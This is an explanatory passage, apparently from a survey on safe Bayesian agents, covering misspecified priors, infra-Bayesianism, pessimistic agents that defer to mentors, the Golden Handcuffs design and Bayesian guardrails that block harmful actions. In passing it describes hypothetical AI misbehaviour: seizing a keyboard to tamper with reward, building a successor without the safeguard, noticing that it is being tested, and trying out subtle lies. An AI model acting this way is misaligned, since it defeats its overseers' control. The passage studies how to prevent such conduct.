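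The misinformed greedy agent is maximising expected value correctly given its beliefs. Once it has found that the trap arm pays better, it values a pull of that arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, against 0.3 for the other arm. It would prefer the trap arm as long as it put the probability that the arm is risky below 4 per cent. Using the same calculation as in "What a safe record is worth", it would estimate a 0.63 per cent chance of disaster over 100 pulls. The actual rate was about a hundred times higher. Until disaster strikes, each safe pull makes the agent more confident that the arm is safe. The median regret corresponds to about 63 pulls of the trap arm, as we would expect if the agent usually stopped only after a disaster.

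With the wrong prior, posterior sampling did hardly better than the greedy agent, and with the right prior it did somewhat worse, because it continued to pull the trap arm occasionally. Even with the right prior, the greedy agent had a 4 per cent catastrophe rate. No agent knew at the start which arm was the trap, and all of them had to pull one.

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the best-informed Bayesian without being told how common risky worlds were. But it acted as if risk were certain, so when 99 per cent of worlds were safe, it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Whether that is too cautious depends on the size of the loss. A greedy Bayesian that correctly gives risk a 1 per cent probability would avoid the trap arm only if the loss from a disaster were more than 4,000, while the infra-Bayesian agent avoids it whenever the loss is more than 40.

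The experiment's 65 per cent figure is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it seems. A greedy Bayesian with any prior on risk well above 4 per cent would also have settled on the safer arm, so its prior could have been far from 99 per cent and still have served it well. Aryal and colleagues motivate their design with the problem of worlds that an agent cannot represent, but all the agents in this experiment had the risky world among their hypotheses, so it tested only the effect of weighting those hypotheses badly. The infra-Bayesian agent would also have been unprepared for a kind of disaster missing from its hypotheses.

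### What a small error in the prior costs

A prior of 1 per cent where the truth is 99 per cent is an extreme error. For smaller ones, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that the performance of posterior sampling degrades gracefully. Over H steps, an agent with the wrong prior earns an expected total within

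2H² × d × B

of what it would earn with the right one. Here B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions, and d is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With 100 steps, d = 0.0001 and B = 1, the bound is 2, out of a possible 100. For the misinformed agent in the trap bandit, d is 0.98 and B is 9.6, so the bound is about 188,000. That tells us nothing, since the agent could lose at most 960.

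The proof also shows that the wrong prior changes the probability of any event in the agent's history, including a catastrophe, by at most 2Hd. With 100 steps and d = 0.0001, the error therefore adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But the expected loss also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If an action's average loss can be as large as a million, the bound on lost reward rises from 2 to 2 million. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for the worst priors, the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so a better proof could not lower the bound much in general.

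These bounds also depend on the right prior being a meaningful standard. If there is just one true world, the right prior puts all its weight on that world, and an agent that gives that world weight w has d = 1 − w. Over 100 steps, the bound on the change in risk is then informative only if w is above 0.995, and an agent that already gives the truth that much weight has little need of the guarantee.

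The theorem covers posterior sampling and other rules whose choices change gradually with the posterior, but an expected-value agent's choices can change abruptly. In the trap bandit, if a greedy agent's probability that the world is risky falls from 4.1 to 3.9 per cent, it switches to the trap arm. The two arms have almost the same expected reward at that point, but if 4 per cent of worlds are risky, the switch raises the agent's chance of disaster over 100 pulls to about 2.5 per cent. A small error in the prior can therefore greatly change the risk of catastrophe while barely affecting average reward.

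### When the true world is missing

The examples so far in this section have all given the truth some weight. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates what happens when it has none, using an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The agent estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is wrong but harmless for many purposes. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. However much data the agent has seen, at the end of each long block it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been landing, and the other side then lands for twice as long. Reported uncertainty is also unreliable in such cases. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified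 Models* (2023) notes that posteriors are generally not well calibrated when the true distribution is outside the model.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) say in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent in the physical world will normally be missing some hypotheses. An exact description of the world would have an astronomically large number of states, and the world is far more complex than the agent that has to model it. The world also contains the agent itself, and often other agents at least as capable.

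A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner must be able to simulate its world. For example, a learner might know that a function on networks gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which one the function gives by asking for its value on a single network in which every point connects to every other. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is implausible that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but to avoid a particular catastrophe, an agent may need only a hypothesis that is accurate about the dangerous action.

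### Infra-Bayesian hypotheses

In infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Kosoy's research on learning theory and AI alignment, a hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions for what follows an action, rather than just one, and the agent assumes the worst one in the set. A self-driving car's hypothesis might give definite probabilities for how the car responds to its brakes, but only a range of probabilities for what other drivers will do. Appel and Kosoy suggest that such partial hypotheses may be much easier to specify and learn than full ones.

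A betting game from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the benefit. An opponent asks the player one of two yes-or-no questions, and for each question, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The player can decline to bet, or can bet on an answer, winning 1.10 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes the choice of question is unrelated to the player's answers expects to gain 0.05 per bet. But the opponent knows the correct answers, can predict the player's, and asks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. The player therefore wins only if both of their answers are right, which has probability 1/4, and loses 0.475 per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian player who makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses the question declines to bet, because in the worst case betting loses on average.

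This caution can also stop an agent from learning. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process chooses both probabilities again at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payoff. It would do so even if the first arm had paid better a thousand times in a row. Ignoring that record is sensible if an adversary controls the payoffs, but it wastes useful evidence if nobody does.

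Infra-Bayesianism does not by itself protect an agent from traps. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in every round, regardless of what happened before. Suppose a gamble can lead to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The true hypothesis must then allow for reward 0 after any action, because every action in the trap gives 0. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0, so an agent in the trap has no regret.

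Some infra-Bayesian learners also explore boldly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. The simple version, described first, assumes the worst of the outcomes it considers possible, but it starts out considering very few outcomes possible. If it has no idea what an action might lead to, it tries the action to find out. Otherwise it picks the action with the best apparent guarantee, which is usually too optimistic. The agent in the trap bandit, by contrast, was pessimistic about which kind of world it was in. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent takes a gamble thus depends on where its designers apply the worst-case rule (see "Agents that plan for the worst plausible world").

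Computation is another obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm has regret that grows roughly with the square root of time, but they show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions in which the state doesn't change. To be useful in the real world, partial hypotheses may also need more detail than any agent could hold.

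### Posterior sampling among wrong models

A posterior sampler whose models are all wrong still has to act on one of them, and its actions determine which evidence it gets. Dai and colleagues show that when the sampler has two models that recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model better predicts the results of each action.

In the self-defeating case, each model poorly predicts the reward of the action it recommends. Suppose model A predicts average rewards of 1.0 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, while model B predicts 0.4 and 0.9. The true averages are 0.5 and 0.6. When the agent follows A, it takes the first action and gets about 0.5, which is closer to B's prediction. It then shifts towards B and takes the second action, whose reward of about 0.6 is closer to A's prediction. The agent keeps switching between the two actions, however much data it collects.

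If each model instead predicts the results of its own recommendation better than the other does, the agent eventually settles on one of them for good. Early luck decides which, so the agent may settle on the one that recommends the worse action. Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm choosing between a high and a low price. Sales at the high price may support the model that recommends it, and sales at the low price may support the other, so a firm that settles on the wrong price never discovers its mistake. If one model fits better under both actions, the agent converges on that model, even though it may recommend the worse action.

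The first two patterns can both be dangerous if both models leave out some hazard. Suppose the second action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that neither model includes. An agent that switches back and forth, taking this action half the time, has a 39 per cent chance of causing this catastrophe within 1,000 epochs. An agent that locks in the second action has a 63 per cent chance, and one that locks in the first has none. With many models, Dai and colleagues expect endless fluctuation among all of them to become rarer, and agents to settle on one model or a small group.

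### Inexact updating

Even with a sound prior and a complete set of hypotheses, most agents can only approximate their posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that a small but persistent error in the approximation can make the regret of posterior sampling grow in proportion to time. The approximation may keep giving too much weight to a bad action, so the agent keeps trying it, or it may leave out the best action, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

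The gamble becomes more dangerous when an approximation gives the false hypothesis too much weight. Suppose harmless evidence has reduced the hypothesis's exact weight to one in a billion, but the approximation still draws it once in 1,000 epochs on average. Over 1,000 epochs, the agent's lifetime risk is then 63 per cent instead of one in a million. Approximations that drop unlikely possibilities avoid this, but they may also drop a small probability that an action is deadly, which leads to neglected danger. Variational inference, a common method, tends to fit the most probable region of the posterior and underweight the rest.

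For some kinds of error, Phan and colleagues restore good long-run performance by making the agent occasionally take a random action. The probability of a random action must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the agent tries every action infinitely often. In a world with traps, these random actions do more harm than the errors they correct. If an agent with two actions, one of them fatal, chooses at random with probability 1/t at step t, it has a 94 per cent chance of taking the fatal action within 100 steps.

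Later research has made approximate sampling more reliable without such forced exploration. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several families of approximate samplers designed to keep regret competitive with exact sampling. *PFN-TS* (2026), which uses a pretrained neural network to approximate the posterior, splits the regret into what exact sampling would incur and an additional amount due to the sampler's errors. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) does not assume that the true world was drawn from the prior, so its proof has to limit the approximation error at the best action as well as at the chosen one. All of these results concern regret, so a small average increase could still include a rare disaster.

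Designers can test for inexact updating. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) describes simulation-based calibration, which draws many worlds from the prior, simulates data from each, and checks whether the approximate posteriors match the worlds that produced the data. This can reveal a faulty approximation before the agent acts, but passing the check is no evidence that the prior is sound or the set of hypotheses complete, because every simulated world comes from that prior.

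## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

Pessimism is a decision rule that guards against both false hope and neglected danger. A pessimistic agent learns in the same way as an expected-value agent, but it values each policy under the least favourable hypothesis in a set of plausible ones, rather than averaging over hypotheses. It then follows the policy whose worst case is best. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but among the outcomes that a single hypothesis allows.

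### How the worst case removes the gamble

In the running example, the gamble is worth 0 in the true world and 1 under the false hypothesis, so its worst case is 0. The ordinary action is worth r either way. If both hypotheses are in the set, a pessimistic agent refuses the gamble whenever r is above 0. It still refuses after the equipment fault that makes an expected-value agent gamble. A bigger prize under the false hypothesis would make no difference, because the gamble's worst case would still be 0.

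The agent can't plan for the worst of all its hypotheses, because if the set is broad, nearly every action is deadly under at least one of them, which leaves the agent no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Choosing the plausible hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter therefore leave out the least probable hypotheses. A number β (beta) between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic their agent is. At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across this set is highest.

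| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of a bold policy | Value of a cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the set contains A, B and C. The bold policy's worst case is 0.1, so the agent is cautious. With β = 0.85, the set contains only A and B. The bold policy's worst case rises to 0.8, so the agent is bold. An expected-value agent would also be bold, since the bold policy's average value is about 0.79.

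The hypotheses left out of the set always have a total weight below 1 − β. So if the hypotheses under which an action is fatal have a total weight of 1 − β or more, at least one of them is in the set, and one is enough to bring the action's worst case down to 0. With β = 0.999, the agent takes a fatal action only if it gives the danger a probability below 0.1 per cent. An expected-value agent that already earned 0.9 would accept a probability of almost 10 per cent. Pessimism also makes errors in the prior less harmful. If the agent gives a real danger a probability of 1 per cent when it should give 99 per cent, as in the trap bandit, the action's worst case is still 0.

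However, the agent still averages over outcomes within each hypothesis. Suppose that under every hypothesis, an action kills one time in ten and otherwise gives a reward of 1 forever. The action's lowest expected reward under any hypothesis is then 0.9, so an agent that ordinarily earns 0.6 takes it. The rule guards against uncertainty about which world the agent is in, but not against a risk that is the same under every hypothesis.

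### When the mentor takes over

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter's design adds a mentor. Before each action, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world from its posterior and one about the mentor's policy from a second posterior. It then calculates the value of following the mentor if both hypotheses are right. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the random amount is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses the action with probability 0.2.

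The mentor also takes over whenever every policy has a worst case of 0. So that this doesn't go on forever, the designers must always keep real rewards above some small positive number.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's actual policy. They prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because every hypothesis in the set eventually agrees with the truth about the results of the actions the agent takes, so the worst-case value of its policy approaches the true value. The probability that the agent calls on the mentor goes to zero.

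Like the guarantee for Mentee, this one compares the two policies from wherever the agent is, so it would still hold if the agent were in a trap. It also gives no rate. A separate theorem covers safety.

### Never the first to cause an event

The safety theorem covers any event, such as "the agent opens the valve", that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action within set limits on time and memory. For any such event, a high enough β makes it very probable that the agent will never cause it unless the mentor has already caused it.

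1. Imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards.
2. Until the event happens, the twin predicts everything as well as the truth does, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
3. As long as the twin's weight is above 1 − β, the twin must be in the agent's set.
4. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses something else or, if every policy has a worst case of 0, calls the mentor.
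5. Misleading observations may reduce the weight of the true world, and the twin's weight with it. But a standard result about fair bets implies that the true world's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value with a probability of at most 1 per cent.

Together, these steps limit the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event to

(1 − β) / (the twin's prior weight)

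This is a limit on lifetime risk, so it doesn't grow with the number of epochs. For the probability of safety to be at least 1 − δ, we need 1 − β to be at most δ times the twin's prior weight.

The twin keeps its weight because the agent never tests it, as with the false hypothesis in the running example. The pessimistic agent responds only to the twin that predicts hell, whereas the destruction theorem relied on one that predicts heaven.

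If the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, holding the risk to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions could first raise the weight of the true world. If that weight rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the twin's would rise from 0.001 to 0.05, and β = 0.9995 would be enough.

The designers don't have to define the catastrophe if they have a limit on how hard it is to recognise and set β high enough for events of that complexity. The theorem can also cover delayed harm, because "the agent takes an action that will probably cause a disaster later" is itself an event. But Cohen and Hutter warn in their forum post that this event may be much harder to compute than the disaster. The theorem also limits the probability of each event separately, so with a hundred different catastrophes and a limit of 0.1 per cent on each, the total risk could be as high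 as 10 per cent.

Pessimism may also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and the hypothesis that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An expected-value agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set would judge this plan by the first, under which the reward would be low because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and add that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

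### Could a safe agent ever act for itself?

In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism we could trust. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same concern in a comment, arguing that a method that ignores what people value may not be able to both rule out all catastrophes and remain useful enough to replace other techniques. If β is set high enough, the agent might always defer to the mentor.

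Taken literally, "always" contradicts the theorem, because the probability that the agent defers goes to zero for any fixed β. But the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, so the agent could defer for longer than anyone would be willing to wait.

How long it takes depends on the type of error. If each observation halves the odds of a false hypothesis, 27 observations reduce its weight by a factor of more than 100 million, so even a very high β adds little delay when ordinary evidence can correct the mistake. But there can be no evidence against the twin that punishes opening the valve until someone opens it. After the mentor has done so once, another twin punishes the second opening, and another the third. Each has only somewhat less weight than the one before, so the mentor may have to open the valve many times before the agent can.

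Cohen and Hutter hope that the agent could outperform a human. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. But protection against a rare catastrophe may need a much higher β. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, if an event takes 20 bits to describe, the twin has a weight of about one in a million, even if the agent is almost sure of everything else about its world. Holding the risk to 1 per cent then requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁸.

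### A penalty that never comes

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in April 2026, averages over all its hypotheses, like an expected-value agent, so it doesn't have to choose a set of plausible ones. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers include some hypotheses that also predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The name refers to pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving. Similarly, an agent that has always received good rewards has much to lose from a scheme that might lead to −L.

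In the running example, suppose the agent gives the false promise of heaven a weight of 0.01 and a permanent reward of −L after the gamble a weight of 0.001. With L = 199, the gamble is worth

0.01 × 1 − 0.001 × 199 = −0.189

The agent refuses it even if its ordinary reward is 0, although it gives heaven ten times the weight of the penalty.

The agent follows its best policy as long as that policy's predicted value stays above −1. If the value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Suppose a novel step has a 1 per cent probability of leading to −L forever. Everything else can be worth at most 1, so the value of the step is at most

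0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × L

which reaches −1 at L = 199. If another action has a value above −1, the agent takes that instead. If none does, it hands over control. In either case it doesn't take the novel step. If the probability of −L were one in a million, L would have to be about 2 million for the same calculation to rule the step out.

Since real rewards never go below 0, evidence gradually counts against the hypotheses that predict −L in familiar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires is at most

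L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world. With L = 199, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, this is about 137,000 steps over the agent's whole life.

The agent also gives randomly chosen mentors control from time to time, to learn what they can achieve. At each step t when the agent is in control, it starts such a period with probability 1 divided by the cube root of t. The period lasts about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, these periods would take up about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about 4 per cent around step 10¹².

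Thanks to this exploration, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen take the difference between the best mentor's value and the agent's at each step, counting it as zero if the agent is ahead, and square it. Over T steps, the expected total of these squares grows no faster than

T^(2/3) log T

so the average shortfall goes to zero. The constants are large, however. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 199, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total until T is about 10¹⁶, so until then the bound guarantees nothing.

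### Novelty as a warning sign

Plaut argues in a research agenda that many safety failures happen when an AI system meets situations unlike those it learned from. On this view, an agent should detect such situations and then ask for help or do something known to be safe. Engineers often train a separate model to detect them, and Plaut and colleagues measure the distance between situations. The Golden Handcuffs agent has no separate detector, because novelty directly lowers the value it predicts.

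But every moment is new in some detail, so an agent that stopped for anything new would never act. The agent needs to pick out the moments that are new in a way that is simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure for this called stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced.

The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history in order and stops exactly there, without looking ahead. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, illustrate this with directions to a driver. "Take exit number N" requires more bits as N grows, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't know that a bridge is coming.

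"The first time the pressure passes 80" is a short instruction, so that moment has low stopping complexity. A program that stops at the 5,317th time must also contain that number, which takes a dozen or more extra bits. An event therefore becomes less novel each time it recurs. An ordinary moment with a unique but complicated combination of details has high stopping complexity, so it doesn't raise the alarm.

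Few moments can be novel in this sense. As Andreev and colleagues explain, a program can stop at most once in any one history, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. So a history of any length has fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

A weakness of this measure is that it treats good and bad news alike. It also gives little warning about a familiar action that goes wrong once in 10,000 uses, because the action is no longer novel by the time it goes wrong.

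### The safety proof

Ebtekar and Cohen's proof uses a related quantity called the stopping probability, the chance that a program of random bits would stop at exactly this moment. If some k-bit program stops at that moment, the stopping probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the history so far, and run a stopping program alongside it. If the stopping program halts, the combined hypothesis gives reward −L forever.
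2. The agent's prior covers all computable worlds, so it includes every combination of this kind. A combination whose program halts now has fitted everything up to now, so the history doesn't count against it.
3. Adding up these combinations, the agent must give a permanent −L a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the stopping probability.
4. If the stopping probability is high enough compared with 1/L, the calculation for the novel step applies, and the predicted value is −1 or less.

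The agent therefore never takes an action that leads to such a moment. Let K(E) be the number of bits in the shortest program that recognises an event E. The first occurrence of E has a stopping complexity of at most about K(E). If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the event, the agent never causes E until a mentor has.

This guarantee is stronger than the 2020 theorem in two respects. It has no failure probability to accumulate over epochs or over different catastrophes, provided that each catastrophe has a short enough description. It also doesn't require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. The prior weight of the true world appears in the bounds on regret and on safety deferrals, but not in the safety theorem. The guarantee therefore still holds if the third premise for trust fails because the true world is missing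 from the hypotheses, although it requires the agent to calculate its predictions correctly.

### What the guarantee costs

For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even without the constant factor 2^C. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program that recognised a disaster from raw camera and sensor data would probably be much longer, although it could sometimes be shortened by referring to something in the history, as the driver's directions refer to the bridge.

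With L = 10³⁰, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, the limit on the expected number of safety deferrals is about 7 × 10³². The regret bound is useless for even longer, because the same term as before exceeds the largest possible total until T is about 10¹⁸².

These are upper limits, so the agent might in principle do much better. But the safety theorem also implies a lower limit on how long the mentors must stay in charge, because it restricts harmless events as much as harmful ones. The agent can cause an event for the nth time only if

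n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C)

Suppose the event is "another step has passed", which occurs at every step, and a program needs 10 bits to recognise it. If the designers choose the smallest L that the theorem allows for their catastrophe, C cancels, and we can calculate the earliest step at which the agent could act for itself.

| Bits needed to describe the catastrophe | L, leaving out the constant factor | First step at which the agent could act |
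|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | About 40 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | About 10⁹ |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | About 2 × 10²³ |

At one step per second, the agent would wait 38 years in the second case and almost half a million times the age of the universe in the third. So if the designers insist on this guarantee for anything but the simplest catastrophes, a safe agent would in practice always defer, as Shah worried it might.

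A smaller L might still prevent many disasters, since the theorem's value is sufficient but not necessary. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether designers can find a useful balance between safety and performance. An agent with a smaller L may well be safer than one with no penalty, but the theorem would not apply to catastrophes with longer descriptions.

### Safe mentors and lost opportunities

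Both designs move the question of trust from the agent to the mentors, who may cause the catastrophe themselves. Judging by the table, the mentors would also be in charge for a very long time, so even rare mistakes would add up. If a mentor causes a harmful event that the world survives, that event then has a precedent, and the agent has less reason to avoid repeating it.

Mentors also have to act in situations the agent has created. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin isn't fair. A mentor acting alone would probably never have caused this. But under the safety theorem, a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause it first, so the mentor probably makes the final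 flip after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to certainty. In a dangerous setting, a mentor who would never have caused a disaster alone could complete one in the same way. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that mentors inherit the results of earlier actions, and they call for research on whether mentors can stay safe.

The Golden Handcuffs agent also can't achieve a new, beneficial outcome if that outcome is simple to describe and no mentor can achieve it. For example, the first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first release of a dangerous pathogen. More capable or adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, if their designers could show that the mentors were safe.

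An agent that never goes far beyond its mentors offers little advantage over imitating them. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, also applies pessimism to imitation. Given a limit on the probability that a demonstrator causes some event, the theory provides a limit for the imitator too, even though the imitator learns as it acts in a world that never resets. Because the imitator has no reward to pursue, it has no incentive to take the gamble, but it also has none to improve on the demonstrator.

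Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem covers the event "the agent builds a successor" if it has a short enough description and no mentor has caused it before. But the description would probably have to be long to cover every program or device that could count as a successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem open.

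### From the ideal agent to a working one

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its prior covers all computable worlds. Cohen and Hutter restrict their agent's hypotheses to those that a program can run within limits on time and memory. A computer can then approximate the agent's policy, but far too slowly for a complex world. Cohen worries that any practical shortcut might invalidate the safety results.

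In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a possible shortcut, which is to train an adversarial world model. This model is trained to predict the agent's observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model, while giving the agent as little reward as possible within that limit. The agent then practises inside the adversarial model. The more predictive accuracy the adversarial model is allowed to lose, the more pessimistic the agent becomes.

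Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which people caught and punished. The most accurate model might predict punishment only for detectable lies. The adversary can choose another model that fits the data but predicts punishment for every lie. The agent can try out subtle lies in that model and find that it never gains from them.

The adversary may also find a plausible disaster for every action, so the agent can't act at all. Cohen suggests adding data that show some actions to be harmless, or being pessimistic only about chosen questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but use ordinary averages for far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This makes the agent more useful, but it gives up protection against dangers that nobody thought to include, which was the main attraction of the 2020 theorem. A different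 approach estimates the probability of harm for each proposed action and blocks the action if that probability is too high (see "Blocking actions by a bound on the probability of harm").

AIXI Labs, a small non-profit whose core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar, plans to apply the strongest ideas from this theory to agents built on language models. Such an agent would have to find its dangerous hypotheses by search or training, whereas the ideal agent has them all from the start. Cohen regards an agent that is too pessimistic to be useful as a graceful failure. It is more dangerous if the adversary never finds the hypothesis under which a particular action is fatal, because the agent would then take that action with no sign that a hypothesis was missing.

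## Blocking actions by a bound on the probability of harm

Pessimism has to be part of how an agent plans, so it doesn't help with an agent that someone else has already built. Designers can instead add a guardrail, a separate system that checks each proposed action and blocks any that might do too much harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and five co-authors work out what such a guardrail could guarantee. Only the guardrail has to be Bayesian, so the agent can be of any kind.

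In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio contrasts a guardrail with safety tests, which are only spot checks. An AI system that passes the tests may still be dangerous in conditions that nobody tested, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. A guardrail would assess every action in the situation where the agent proposes it.

Harm here is a yes-or-no event, and each of the guardrail's hypotheses assigns a probability to harm following each action. The designers have to decide what counts as harm, and they should include delayed effects. Otherwise, the agent could take a series of steps that each do no harm at the time but together make harm unavoidable.

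The guardrail does not use rewards in its calculation. In the running example, the gamble is harmful under the hypothesis with weight 1 − ε, so the guardrail blocks it however much reward the false hypothesis predicts. Neglected danger is harder to block because the hypothesis that predicts harm has only a small weight. Whether the guardrail blocks the action in that case depends on how it combines its hypotheses.

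### A committee with one correct member

The paper illustrates the choice with a committee whose members hold different theories, equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 60 per cent. The average is about 6 per cent, which is ten times too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate, 60 per cent, may well be far too high, but it can't be too low, because the correct member's estimate is one of the ten.

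Like a pessimistic agent, the guardrail can't let every conceivable hypothesis block an action, so it has to consider how plausible each one is. Suppose it has four hypotheses about an action.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 1% |
| C | 0.049 | 30% |
| D | 0.001 | 100% |

The weighted average is 1.9 per cent. If the designers set the threshold at 5 per cent, a guardrail that uses this average allows the action, even though C may be true.

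### A bound for independent data

The first cautious rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its probability of harm, picks the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the estimate. The products for A, B, C and D are 0.0007, 0.0025, 0.0147 and 0.001. The rule picks C, estimates the risk at 30 per cent and blocks the action.

This estimate cannot be too low once the true hypothesis has the largest weight. Call the true hypothesis's weight and probability of harm w* and h*, and those of the chosen hypothesis w and h. Then

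w*·h ≥ w·h ≥ w*·h*

The first step holds because w* is the largest weight, and the second because the chosen hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

If the observations come independently from one fixed source, and all the hypotheses make different predictions about them, the weight of the true hypothesis approaches 1. From some point on, the estimate is therefore never too low, but we cannot tell from the theorem when that point has come. If D is true in the example, it has not come yet, because the estimate is 30 per cent when it should be 100 per cent.

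The conditions also exclude the hardest cases, in which two hypotheses differ only about an action nobody has taken. And a learning agent keeps changing what it does, so its observations do not come from one fixed source.

### How far the true hypothesis can fall

The second rule works for any kind of data. It relies on a bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never drops below δ times its prior weight. The rule therefore does not require the true hypothesis to have the highest posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses the same bound.

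To see why it holds, consider the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, 1/w, which grows as the weight shrinks. Take the lever from "Hypotheses and Bayes' rule", and suppose that the stingy hypothesis, with weight 0.9, is true. The inverse is 1/0.9, or about 1.111. The next pull pays out with probability 0.2, which would cut the weight to 0.692 and raise the inverse to 1.444. With probability 0.8 it doesn't pay, which would raise the weight to 0.973 and cut the inverse to 1.028. The average of the new inverse is

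0.2 × 1.444 + 0.8 × 1.028 ≈ 1.111

exactly as before.

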